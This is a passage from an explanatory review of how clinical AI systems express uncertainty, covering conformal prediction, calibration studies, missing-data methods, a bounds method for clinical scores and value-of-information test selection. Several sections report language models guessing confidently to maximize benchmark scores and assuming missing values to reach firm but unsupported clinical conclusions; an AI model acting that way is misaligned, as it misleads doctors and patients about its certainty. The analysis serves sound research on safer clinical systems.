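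None of these methods is best in every setting. For questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested several ways of prompting for stated percentages and repeated answers, and no variant was consistently better calibrated than the basic versions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a list of possible answers instead of a percentage. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. It works on top of any predictor that gives each possible answer a score, and the usual procedure for a diagnosis runs as follows:

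1. Choose an acceptable error rate *α*, such as 10%, and collect *n* past cases with known diagnoses that the predictor did not see in training.
2. For each past case, subtract from 1 the probability that the predictor gave to the true diagnosis. The result is that case's error score.
3. Sort the error scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *q*.
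4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the predictor gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.75, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of 25% or more.

The list contains the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − *α*, here 90%, if the new patient comes from the same population as the past cases. The new patient's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This coverage guarantee doesn't require the predictor to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor predictor produces longer lists.

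But the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Suppose 1,000 people have chest pain and 100 of them are having a heart attack. If the lists include the true diagnosis for only 45 of those 100 and for 855 of the other 900, coverage is exactly 90%, even though most of the heart attacks are missing from the lists. The method also ignores how harmful it would be to miss each diagnosis. For the sweating patient in the earlier example, a cut-off of 25% puts strain and reflux on the list but leaves off heart attack, although its 20% probability is well above the threshold for referral.

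Developers can run the procedure separately for each diagnosis or patient group, so that the guarantee holds within each one. This requires enough past cases of every kind, and the guarantee is still an average within the group. In general, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual without strong extra assumptions or lists too long to be useful. The guarantee can also fail when the population changes, so a hospital in Copenhagen could not have relied on error scores from patients in Leeds.

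### Why training can produce overconfidence

Language models don't necessarily start out overconfident. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the training objective penalises probabilities that don't match how often each continuation occurs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after this first stage but not after later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want.

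Human preferences are one likely reason language models sound sure of their answers. Developers often train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the language model learns to sound confident.

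Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, put more weight on how developers test models. They first explain why models make things up. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

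Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance in these cases, but the usual tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p*, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

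The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model so in the question. With a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

"I don't know" still scores 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile when

*p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, that is, *p* > *t*.

At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a misprint). A model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it is 80% sure and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points if it is 70% sure, so it should answer only in the first case. This is the same decision threshold as before, applied to answering instead of treating.

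*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, adds an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two conflict. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated a penalty for wrong answers and the scoring applied it, the safeguard improved every model's score.

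The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering. This suggests that guessing to maximize the score doesn't fully explain why the models answered too often. A model that aimed only to maximize its score, and could accurately estimate the reliability of its answers, could have avoided a negative score once it was given the rule.

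*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts most of the argument but narrows it. A random guess has a real chance of being right on a multiple-choice test, but on an open question guessing helps only if the model has some relevant knowledge. A change in a benchmark's grading affects training directly only when developers also train on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also concedes that evaluations don't directly cause the false answers. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their scores, so the tests shape models indirectly. That seems plausible, but their experiment doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence comes from the tests and how much from raters' preferences.

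Another difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who ask a chatbot about chest pain don't include a scoring rule in their question. The developer of a medical product could add one, and *I-CALM* (2026) studies this kind of instruction for finished models. But unless someone sets the penalty for wrong answers separately for each use, a wrong birthday counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

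*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence that rewards matter. It gave models credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A later section discusses how a clinical system should decide when to withhold an answer.

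### Calibration on clinical questions

Boie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The table gives averages across the specialties, using each model's stated percentage.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
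| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 ranked second on accuracy but fifth on calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration varied even more by subject than by model, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would miss this difference between subjects.

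A model that is always right and always states 90% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, so Boie and colleagues are mistaken in reading that figure as meaning that at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong. With 100 questions per specialty, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% an ECE of about 0.02 on average. So the best two models were off by only a few percentage points, at least on exam questions.

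Tahermazandarani and colleagues got similar results with 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5 answered 82.8% of them correctly and its stated confidence averaged 80.9%, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040. GPT-4o answered 78.4% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 90.9%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered half correctly, with an average stated confidence of almost 99%.

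The paper also added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence barely moved, which the paper treats as a failure, but the questions themselves and the accuracy of the answers hadn't changed either. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so lowering its stated confidence would have made its calibration worse.

The researchers' other test had more worrying results. When they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", GPT-5 still chose a wrong diagnosis or treatment 80.8% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 69%, and only 18.6% of its answers were both wrong and above 80% confidence, the paper's threshold for high confidence. GPT-4o chose a wrong option less often (61.8%), but 42.8% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident. The test was somewhat unfair because the questions still contained all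 their information, so "none of these" would have been a better label for the new option. Even so, GPT-5's confidence figures would have given a doctor more warning than GPT-4o's, although GPT-5 was wrong more often.

Calibration tends to be worse on harder material. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that overconfidence grew with task difficulty, because the models' stated confidence didn't fall as fast as their accuracy. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested somewhat older models on explaining radiology to patients, 88.4% of the most serious errors came with high confidence. The share was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok.

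It is less clear whether larger models are better calibrated. Larger models were better calibrated within the GPT-5 family and on the clinical problems that exposed inflexible reasoning. On medical images, they were more accurate but no better calibrated. A new model's confidence may therefore be unreliable even if the old one's was reliable.

All of these tests also score confidence in a single chosen answer, which is not enough for deciding whether to refer a patient. "Reflux, 80%" could be perfectly calibrated without showing whether the remaining 20% is mostly muscle strain or mostly heart attack.

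### Words instead of numbers

Most chatbot replies contain words such as "likely" or "possible" rather than percentages. For *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker wrote questions in which a patient asks what such a word means as a number, and sent 800 to each of four chatbots in March 2025. ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies, Gemini 2.0 in 93.0%, Grok 2.0 in 76.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of a reply without a number by 4.6, and a more serious condition multiplied them by 3.3.

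The researchers then told the chatbots to give a single probability every time. They compared the results with an earlier pooled analysis of how people read the same words and with the European Commission's definitions for the frequency of side effects.

| Word | People's average reading | European Commission | Average of the four chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% |
| Common | 58.7% | 1–10% | 36.2% |
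| Possible | 43.3% | none | 30.0% |
| Likely | 71.9% | none | 69.1% |

The four chatbots agreed well on "likely", but their average estimates for "common" ranged from 16.5% (Claude) to 65.5% (Gemini). A patient might read in a leaflet that nausea is a common side effect, which officially means it affects at most 1 patient in 10, and then read in a chatbot's answer that it affects about two in three. All four models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the words themselves are ambiguous, and people and regulators already used them differently.

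Hedging phrases such as "I think" or "probably" are not a dependable warning of error either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Of the answers without a hedge, 40.2% were wrong. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one.

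A useful expression of doubt would also give the reason for it, such as a test that nobody has run. Models are much worse at explaining uncertainty than at detecting it. Even the specially trained models of Zhou and colleagues, which were fairly good at recognising uncertain cases, explained the uncertainty with an accuracy of only 0.21 to 0.25.

### What deployed systems display

Most clinical systems already in use are statistical predictors rather than language models, and they seldom show more than one number. A scoping review of papers published up to March 2024 found 130 data-driven clinical systems that were in use, tested in practice or open to the public. Ninety of them expressed some uncertainty in their output, but 68 of those gave only a probability, with no indication of how uncertain that probability was. A few systems added an interval, which would let a doctor distinguish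 a precise estimate of 31% from one that could as easily be 15% or 50%.

A bare probability can be ambiguous. One tool for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, can display "31%". This might mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of the patient's time asleep. "Of 100 patients like this one, 31 have sleep apnoea" would make the meaning clear. QRISK3, a British calculator for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, similarly shows the risk as a grid of icons alongside the percentage, and compares it with that of a healthy person of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

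About half of the systems sorted patients into classes such as "low risk" and "high risk", with or without a number. Only 35 of the papers explained where the cut-offs came from, and in 17 of those the choice was arbitrary. One system called any probability below 50% "low risk". By that standard, the sweating patient's 20% chance of a heart attack would appear as "low risk".

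## How systems treat missing data

A finding is absent if someone looked for it and didn't find it, and unknown if the record has no entry either way. Software that stores both as "no" loses this distinction. If a patient's record doesn't mention sweating, for example, the doctor may have asked, heard "no" and not written it down, nobody may have asked, or the answer may be in another hospital's files. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records*, point out that people use several institutions, so one site's data can lack critical events.

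In the chest-pain example, learning that the patient hasn't been sweating lowers the probability of a heart attack from 10% to about 7%. If nobody asked about sweating, the probability should stay at 10%.

In an intermediate case, the patient describes the pain freely but doesn't mention sweating. Sweating accompanies 45% of heart attacks and 20% of the other cases. If half of the patients who sweat mention it without being asked, 77.5% of heart-attack patients and 90% of the others would not mention it, and the probability of a heart attack falls to 8.7%. An unmentioned symptom is therefore evidence against a diagnosis only to the extent that patients who have the symptom tend to mention it.

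### Why values are missing

The usual classification of missing data goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Data are **missing completely at random** if the gap has nothing to do with the patient, for example when a laboratory technician drops a tube of blood.

Data are **missing at random** if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded facts. *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* required a fresh blood sample from patients with mental capacity but not from those without it. If the record shows who had capacity, analysts can allow for this by comparing patients within each group, as long as the blood values did not affect who gave a sample within a group.

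Data are **missing not at random** if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, or on something else that nobody recorded. A heavy drinker may leave the question about alcohol blank. A doctor may skip a troponin test (a blood test for heart muscle damage) because the patient looks well, without recording that impression. The recorded data can't show whether values are missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the missing values.

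In ordinary care, doctors tend to order tests when something worries them, so the order is informative even before the result arrives. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of the tests, the mere presence of an order was significantly associated with survival three years later, although even a trivial association can be significant with so many patients. There was stronger evidence in the timing of the orders, which predicted survival more accurately than the test results did for 118 of 174 tests.

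The meaning of a missing test result depends on why doctors order the test. *Assessment of Temporal Selection Bias in Genomic Testing* followed 4,777 people with cancer. Those who had genomic tests later in their illness survived for less time than they would have if the timing had been unrelated to risk, probably because doctors ordered many of these tests after a relapse. For these patients, not having been tested yet was a fairly good sign. Dialysis patients, by contrast, are supposed to have regular blood tests. In *Regular laboratory testing and patient survival among patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis*, which covers 34,950 people in Korea, those without regular tests died at a rate of 85.8 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 79.0 for the rest. The difference is small and isn't adjusted for how ill the patients were, but it suggests that missing tests were a bad sign in this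 group.

### Filling in values or doing without them

Researchers who study old records can leave out the incomplete ones, although Weber and colleagues warn that this introduces biases. A system advising on live patients can't leave out those whose records are incomplete.

The simplest alternative is to fill in one value, such as the average, the normal result or a prediction from the patient's other data. Suppose a different patient with chest pain has no troponin result, and 90% of similar patients have a normal one. Suppose also that a statistical predictor would put the probability of a heart attack at 2% if the troponin were normal and 40% if it were raised. Filling in "normal" gives 2%, which is below the 5% threshold for referral, and the output doesn't show that nobody measured the troponin.

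Multiple imputation fills the gap several times, drawing values in proportion to how likely they are, and combines the results. Ten draws might contain nine normal results and one raised one:

(9 × 2% + 1 × 40%)/10 = 5.8%.

The patient is now above the threshold, but this assumes the 90% holds for patients who didn't have the test. If doctors skip the test mainly when patients look well, perhaps only 2% of untested patients have a raised troponin, and the average falls to about 2.8%. Standard multiple imputation wouldn't detect this because it assumes that data are missing at random.

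The other data in a patient's record are often a poor substitute for a missing test result. Mohammad, Theisen-Toupal and Arnaout searched 69.4 million blood tests for rules that predict a result from age, sex, recent diagnoses and earlier results (*Advantages and Limitations of Anticipating Laboratory Test Results*, 2014). They found some reliable rules, mostly for repeats of routine tests, but concluded that such rules could not generally replace the test.

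A missingness indicator is an extra yes-or-no input that records whether a value is missing. The predictor can then learn from past cases what a missing troponin result usually meant for the patient. This uses the information in test orders, but it also ties the predictor to the ordering habits of the hospital that supplied the data. If that hospital starts testing everyone with chest pain on arrival, a missing troponin result may only mean that the patient has just arrived.

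Developers can also train separate models for different combinations of available inputs, for example one with troponin and one without, so that no missing values need to be filled in. This becomes difficult when many inputs are optional. Ten optional inputs can be present or missing in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and many of those combinations will have too few past cases to train on.

Fixed fill-in values, indicators and smaller models work when a live case has missing data, as long as the developers built them in from the start. Multiple imputation needs more adaptation because statisticians designed it for finished datasets, where the usual advice is to use the patient's eventual outcome when filling in missing values. A live patient has no outcome yet, so the developers have to store a version that uses only what is known when the doctor consults the system.

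All four methods produce an answer without telling the doctor that the missing result could reverse it. In the troponin example, the doctor sees only "5.8%", although the figure will be either 2% or 40% once the result is in.

### The bounds method

Many clinical scores sort patients into a few categories, and a missing item matters only if it could move the patient from one category to another. To check this, a system can calculate the lowest and highest totals still possible by giving every unknown item its fewest points and then its most. If both totals fall in the same category, the case is determinable and the system can report that category. For a score with one threshold *T*, this means the lowest total is at least *T* or the highest is below *T*.

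The HEART score for chest pain gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk and 7 or more high risk. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) gives the example of a patient with 2 documented points and an unknown troponin. The total could be 2 to 4, which spans low and moderate risk, so the system has to request the troponin result. If the patient had 0 documented points, the total could only be 0 to 2, which is low risk whatever the troponin result, so the system wouldn't need to request it. These points are not probabilities, and the 5% threshold doesn't apply to them.

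When several values are unknown, it helps to ask about one at a time, because one answer can make the others unnecessary. Suppose a patient has 1 documented point, and both the troponin and the risk factors are unknown. The total could be anything from 1 to 5. If the troponin turns out to be normal, the range narrows to 1 to 3, and the risk factors can no longer change the category.

The method requires no assumption about why a value is missing, so it is valid for all three kinds of missing data. However, it gives a very unlikely value as much weight as a likely one, so it can classify a case as undetermined when a doctor would be nearly certain of the category.

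### Whether language models check the bounds

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when a patient's data are enough to determine the result of a clinical score. Eight models were first asked to explain 16 scores, and each was then tested only on those it had explained correctly. Of the 94 cases, 32 had complete information, 30 had gaps that could not change the result and 32 had gaps that could. For each case, the model had to answer that the patient met the criterion, that the patient did not meet it, or that it could not determine which.

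One of the scores, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives 2 points for a previous stroke and 1 each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. A total of 2 or more counts as high risk. A 65-year-old who has had a stroke is therefore at high risk even if the record omits everything else, because the total must be between 2 and 5. The paper gives this range as 3 to 5, but the error doesn't affect the answer. If the record also omits any history of stroke, the total could be from 0 to 5, and the right answer is "unable to determine".

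The models were almost always right when they had complete information. The table shows the share of correct answers on incomplete cases, first when the researchers told the models to think step by step, then when they added a strong warning to answer only if sure.

| Model | Determinable | Determinable, with warning | Undeterminable | Undeterminable, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 85% | 57% | 57% |
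| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 86% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 93% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 73% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 89% | 36% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 69% |

Premature judgment was the bigger problem, and it got worse when the researchers asked only for a final answer. GPT-5.2 then recognised just 11% of the undeterminable cases. There were also errors in the other direction. In one case, a newborn had 7 points on the Apgar score, with the muscle tone score missing. GPT-5.2 said it couldn't tell, although 7 is already normal and muscle tone can only add 0 to 2 points.

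Watanabe and colleagues found that models doing better on undeterminable cases tended to do worse on determinable ones (a rank correlation of −0.45 across the eight models and three prompts). They conclude that reducing premature judgments inevitably increases needless abstention, but the table doesn't quite support "inevitably". With the warning, Llama 4 Maverick lost about as much on determinable cases as it gained on undeterminable ones, while Gemini 3 Pro, o3-pro and GPT-4o improved on undeterminable cases and lost nothing on determinable ones. Each percentage rests on only 21 to 32 cases, so Claude's fall from 100% to 93% amounts to two answers.

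A physician classified the 125 errors that the models made when they thought step by step without the warning. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model had assumed a plausible value for something missing and drawn a firm conclusion from it. In another 18, it had abstained or assumed the worst just because data was missing. The paper says the 125 errors came from 333 responses, but its case counts add up to 666, which makes the error rate about 19% rather than 38%.

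Gemini 3 Pro made such an assumption when assessing a patient with pancreatitis. Four of the eight items on a severity score were normal and the other four were missing, and the disease counts as severe at 3 points. Gemini calculated that three of the four missing results would have to be abnormal, judged this unlikely and answered "not met". That might be reasonable as an estimate of probability, but it was a guess about whether the patient met the criterion, and a doctor could not have learned this from the final answer. Doctors may well make the same assumption, but the researchers didn't test any, on the grounds that a person can in principle score 100%.

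Asking the models to check their own answers didn't help. On undeterminable cases, o3-pro approved 28 of its 32 step-by-step answers, and only 8 of those 28 were right.

### Leaving the check to ordinary code

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician in Chile, tested a system in which a language model reads the doctor's note and ordinary code does the reasoning. The model marks each item as present, absent or unknown and must quote the exact words that support its reading. If the quotation isn't in the note, the code changes the item to unknown. The code then calculates the bounds and asks the clinician only about items that could change the category.

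The test used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of six calculators, including HEART. Half were designed so that the notes did not determine the patient's risk category. A simulated clinician answered the systems' questions. The table compares the bounds method with three alternatives: asking about every missing item, treating missing items as normal, and using an agent. The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, which read the note and could ask questions, run the calculator or give an answer. In the other three systems, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes. Under-triage here means placing a patient in a lower-risk category than the true one.

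| | Ask about everything | Bounds | Agent | Missing means normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Questions per case | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Questions that could not change the category | 48.1% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Answered too early | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 40.0% |
| Under-triage | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |

Treating missing items as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a category. In further simulations where the notes were read perfectly, the accuracy of this approach fell from 96.4% when 10% of items were missing to 82.4% when half were.

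The most accurate method can still under-triage the most patients. In another round, the simulated clinician couldn't answer 10% of the questions and got 5% wrong. Treating missing items as normal then had the highest accuracy, at 88.0%, against 87.0% for the bounds method and 83.5% for the agent. It scored highest because it rarely asked anything, while the other systems sometimes had to abstain, which counted as an error. But it under-triaged 8.4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the bounds method and 0.5% for the agent. The bounds method kept under-triage that low by assigning patients to the highest category still possible whenever information was unobtainable, which put roughly one patient in ten in too high a category.

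The agent did far better than the ClinDet-Bench results suggest. It was a newer model with a calculator, and it could ask for the information it needed instead of having to declare a case undeterminable. On messier notes full of abbreviations and typing errors, it was slightly more accurate than the bounds method with Haiku (99.8% against 98.6%). The advantages of the bounds method are instead that people can inspect its code, it cannot answer before it has enough facts, and it needs only a small model to read the notes.

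Vera Zúñiga also applied the method to 584 published case reports of real patients. Of these, 52% contained enough information to settle the category. The share was 13% for HEART and 90% for PERC, a checklist for ruling out a clot in the lung. A single failed item decides the PERC result. Assuming that missing items were normal gave the benchmark's category in 69% of the reports. That figure is hard to interpret because the benchmark also treats unmentioned findings as absent or normal, so some of the disagreement must come from how the model and the benchmark's annotators read the notes. Reading errors also affect the bounds, and the benchmark's answer fell outside them in 5% to 7% of the reports.

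The simulation probably makes the systems look better than they are in some respects. A Claude model wrote the notes, and an exploratory comparison suggested that this gave the Claude reader an advantage of about 3 percentage points. The program also removed items at random. In a real note, a doctor might leave out coughing up blood because the patient wasn't doing it, which would make "missing means normal" right more often than in the simulation. The assumption could be wrong more often if information was missing because the patient arrived too ill to answer questions. The 8.5% figure therefore shows that the assumption is dangerous, but it isn't an estimate of how many real patients a hospital would under-triage.

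### Reasoning from silence

Gaps in a patient's own account are harder to handle than gaps in a score, because there is no list of items to check off. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reasoning from silence" for drawing conclusions from missing information that matters to the diagnosis. In its example, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot about a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot recommends routine follow-up without asking how quickly the pain peaked.

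One opinion piece argues that a clinician with very little information would consider more diagnoses, order tests more readily and ask questions, whereas language models treat absence of evidence as absence of disease. The piece presents no new data, so its argument depends on the studies it cites.

The most important of these is Auger and Scott's *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (2026). They simulated 1,000 consultations about headache or facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses, with each transcript containing between 20% and 100% of the relevant facts. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97.5% with complete histories as proof that the models have the knowledge. In Auger and Scott's paper, that figure is how often GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in a list of about five, averaged over all 33 conditions, not its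 accuracy for bleeding around the brain specifically.

They also report that the rate at which a model recognised that it couldn't yet decide "barely moved", rising from 5.2% to 13.8% as the histories were cut from complete to one-fifth complete. In the original, these figures are how often GPT-5.2 answered that it was inappropriate to decide on a brain scan or a lumbar puncture (taking fluid from the spine). The rate more than doubled but was still low for such sparse histories. The models couldn't ask the patient anything, so the experiment can't show whether they would have.

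Auger and Scott's findings on urgency support the argument better. Among patients with dangerous conditions, GPT-5.2 recommended routine follow-up or self-care for 7.0% when the history was complete and 42.9% when it was one-fifth complete. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, the figures were 9.3% and 54.8%. The models had to choose one of four levels of urgency and couldn't decline to answer. Every transcript also ended with a normal neurological examination, which may have made the patients seem less ill.

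Part of the shift towards harmless diagnoses is correct under Bayes' rule. With most of the facts removed, a patient with a brain haemorrhage looks much like anyone else with a headache, and most headaches are harmless. Recommending routine care is a mistake if the remaining probability of an emergency is still above the threshold for urgent review. The study can't show how often that happened because it counted unsafe advice only among the real emergencies, so a model that sent every patient to hospital would have had a perfect score.

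According to the study's abstract, when histories were incomplete, the models discouraged 100% of lumbar punctures in patients with bleeding around the brain. But among all the patients with such a bleed who needed the procedure, GPT-5.2 advised against it in 12.5% and GPT-5-mini in 18.8%. Since the whole set had only about 30 cases of this diagnosis, the 100% seems to be based on a handful of patients at most.

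Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* that virtually no model could flag a question with too little information to answer. They found serious weaknesses, but in exam questions rather than conversations. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis that includes the newer GPT-5.5, argues that noticing an unanswerable question is a separate ability from having well-judged confidence, so a model may have one without the other.

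The last pair of figures comes from a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public by Bean and colleagues. Chatbots working alone from written scenarios identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. Sivanathan and colleagues present the second figure as the chatbots' score, although it measures what the people concluded. They report that the chatbots often named the right condition during the conversation but failed to draw out the missing detail.

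## How systems ask for more information

A missing fact is worth asking for only if the answer could change what the doctor does. The value of information is the expected loss of the best action available now minus the expected loss if the doctor learns the fact before acting.

The sweating patient has a 20% chance of a heart attack. With a cost of 1 for an unneeded referral and 19 for a missed heart attack, referring the patient at once has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. Suppose a blood test has a sensitivity of 90% (it is positive in 90% of heart attacks) and a specificity of 90% (it is negative in 90% of patients without one). Among 100 such patients, the results would be:

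| Result | Heart attack | No heart attack | Chance of a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Negative | 2 | 72 | 2.7% |

The doctor refers the patients with positive results and sends the others home, because their 2.7% chance of a heart attack is below the 5% threshold. The 8 unneeded referrals add a loss of 8 and the 2 missed heart attacks add 38, for a total of 46, or 0.46 per patient. Without the test, the loss is 0.80 per patient, so the test is worth 0.34 per patient before subtracting its own cost.

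For a patient with a 50% chance of a heart attack, the same test is worth nothing. A negative result still leaves a 10% chance, which is above the referral threshold, so the doctor refers the patient whatever the result. The expected loss is 0.50 with or without the test.

With these figures, the test can change the decision only if the starting probability is between about 0.6% and 32%. Its value peaks at 0.76 when the probability is 5%, where referring the patient and sending them home are equally good. If testing itself causes a loss of 0.10, it is worthwhile only between 1.2% and 29%. These limits are the two testing thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer described.

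Spoken questions work the same way. Asking about sweating could only raise the probability of a heart attack from 10% to 20% or lower it to about 7%. The patient should be referred in either case, so the question had no value for that decision.

### Information gain

Many systems instead choose questions by expected information gain, which is the average fall in the entropy of the diagnosis probabilities, calculated with the formula given earlier for repeated answers. The blood test lowers entropy by an average of 0.37 for the patient at 50% and 0.25 for the patient at 20%. A system using information gain would therefore rank the test higher for the patient at 50%, even though the result can affect treatment only for the patient at 20%.

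Information gain can also favour the wrong test for a single patient. The sweating patient's probabilities were 53.3% for strain, 26.7% for reflux and 20% for a heart attack. A perfect test for strain would have a higher information gain than a perfect test for a heart attack, 0.69 against 0.50. But the heart attack test would remove all of the expected loss of 0.80, while the strain test would remove 0.53, because patients without a strain would still need referral and more than half of them would have reflux.

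Information gain is attractive because nobody has to decide how bad each mistake would be. Choosing tests by expected loss requires those judgments as well as the probabilities. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces programs based on Bayesian probability and decision theory back to a 1968 system for kidney disease. Some of these programs reached expert level, but they didn't spread widely, largely because specialists had to supply so many detailed probabilities.

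### When to stop

The simplest rule for when to stop asking for information is a confidence threshold, such as "stop when one diagnosis reaches 90%". A system using this rule would stop when the probability of reflux reached 90%, even if the remaining 10% was all heart attack and a 5% chance of heart attack was enough for referral.

*CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes a rule based on the kind of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is epistemic and an input is missing, the system requests that input. If the uncertainty is aleatoric and the data are complete, the system notifies the doctor that more tests won't help, which could prevent a lot of pointless testing. The system would still request the blood test for the patient at 50%, because the rule doesn't check whether the result could change the decision. The framework is conceptual, with no results from patients.

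A rule based on expected loss stops testing when no remaining test is worth its cost, but it can stop too early if it considers only one test at a time. For the patient at 50%, one blood test would not lower the expected loss, but two negative results would lower the probability to 1.2%, assuming the tests err independently. If the doctor repeats the test after a negative result and sends the patient home after a second negative, the expected loss falls from 0.50 to 0.19, not counting the cost of the tests.

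A program finds such sequences by working backwards, a method mathematicians call Bellman recursion. It calculates the best action and its value after every possible series of results, then uses those values to decide whether the preceding test is worthwhile. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) uses a version of this method to choose between another test and a final diagnosis for people who may have Alzheimer's disease, accounting for the costs of the tests. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of tests, since a doctor could run 12 tests in about 479 million different orders.

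In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) set a limit on the error rate. Using the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, a small language model proposed a diagnosis and a next test at each step. A separate program estimated the chance that the current diagnosis was wrong. If the estimate was low enough, the system accepted the diagnosis. Otherwise it ran the next test, and after a set number of steps it passed the case to a doctor.

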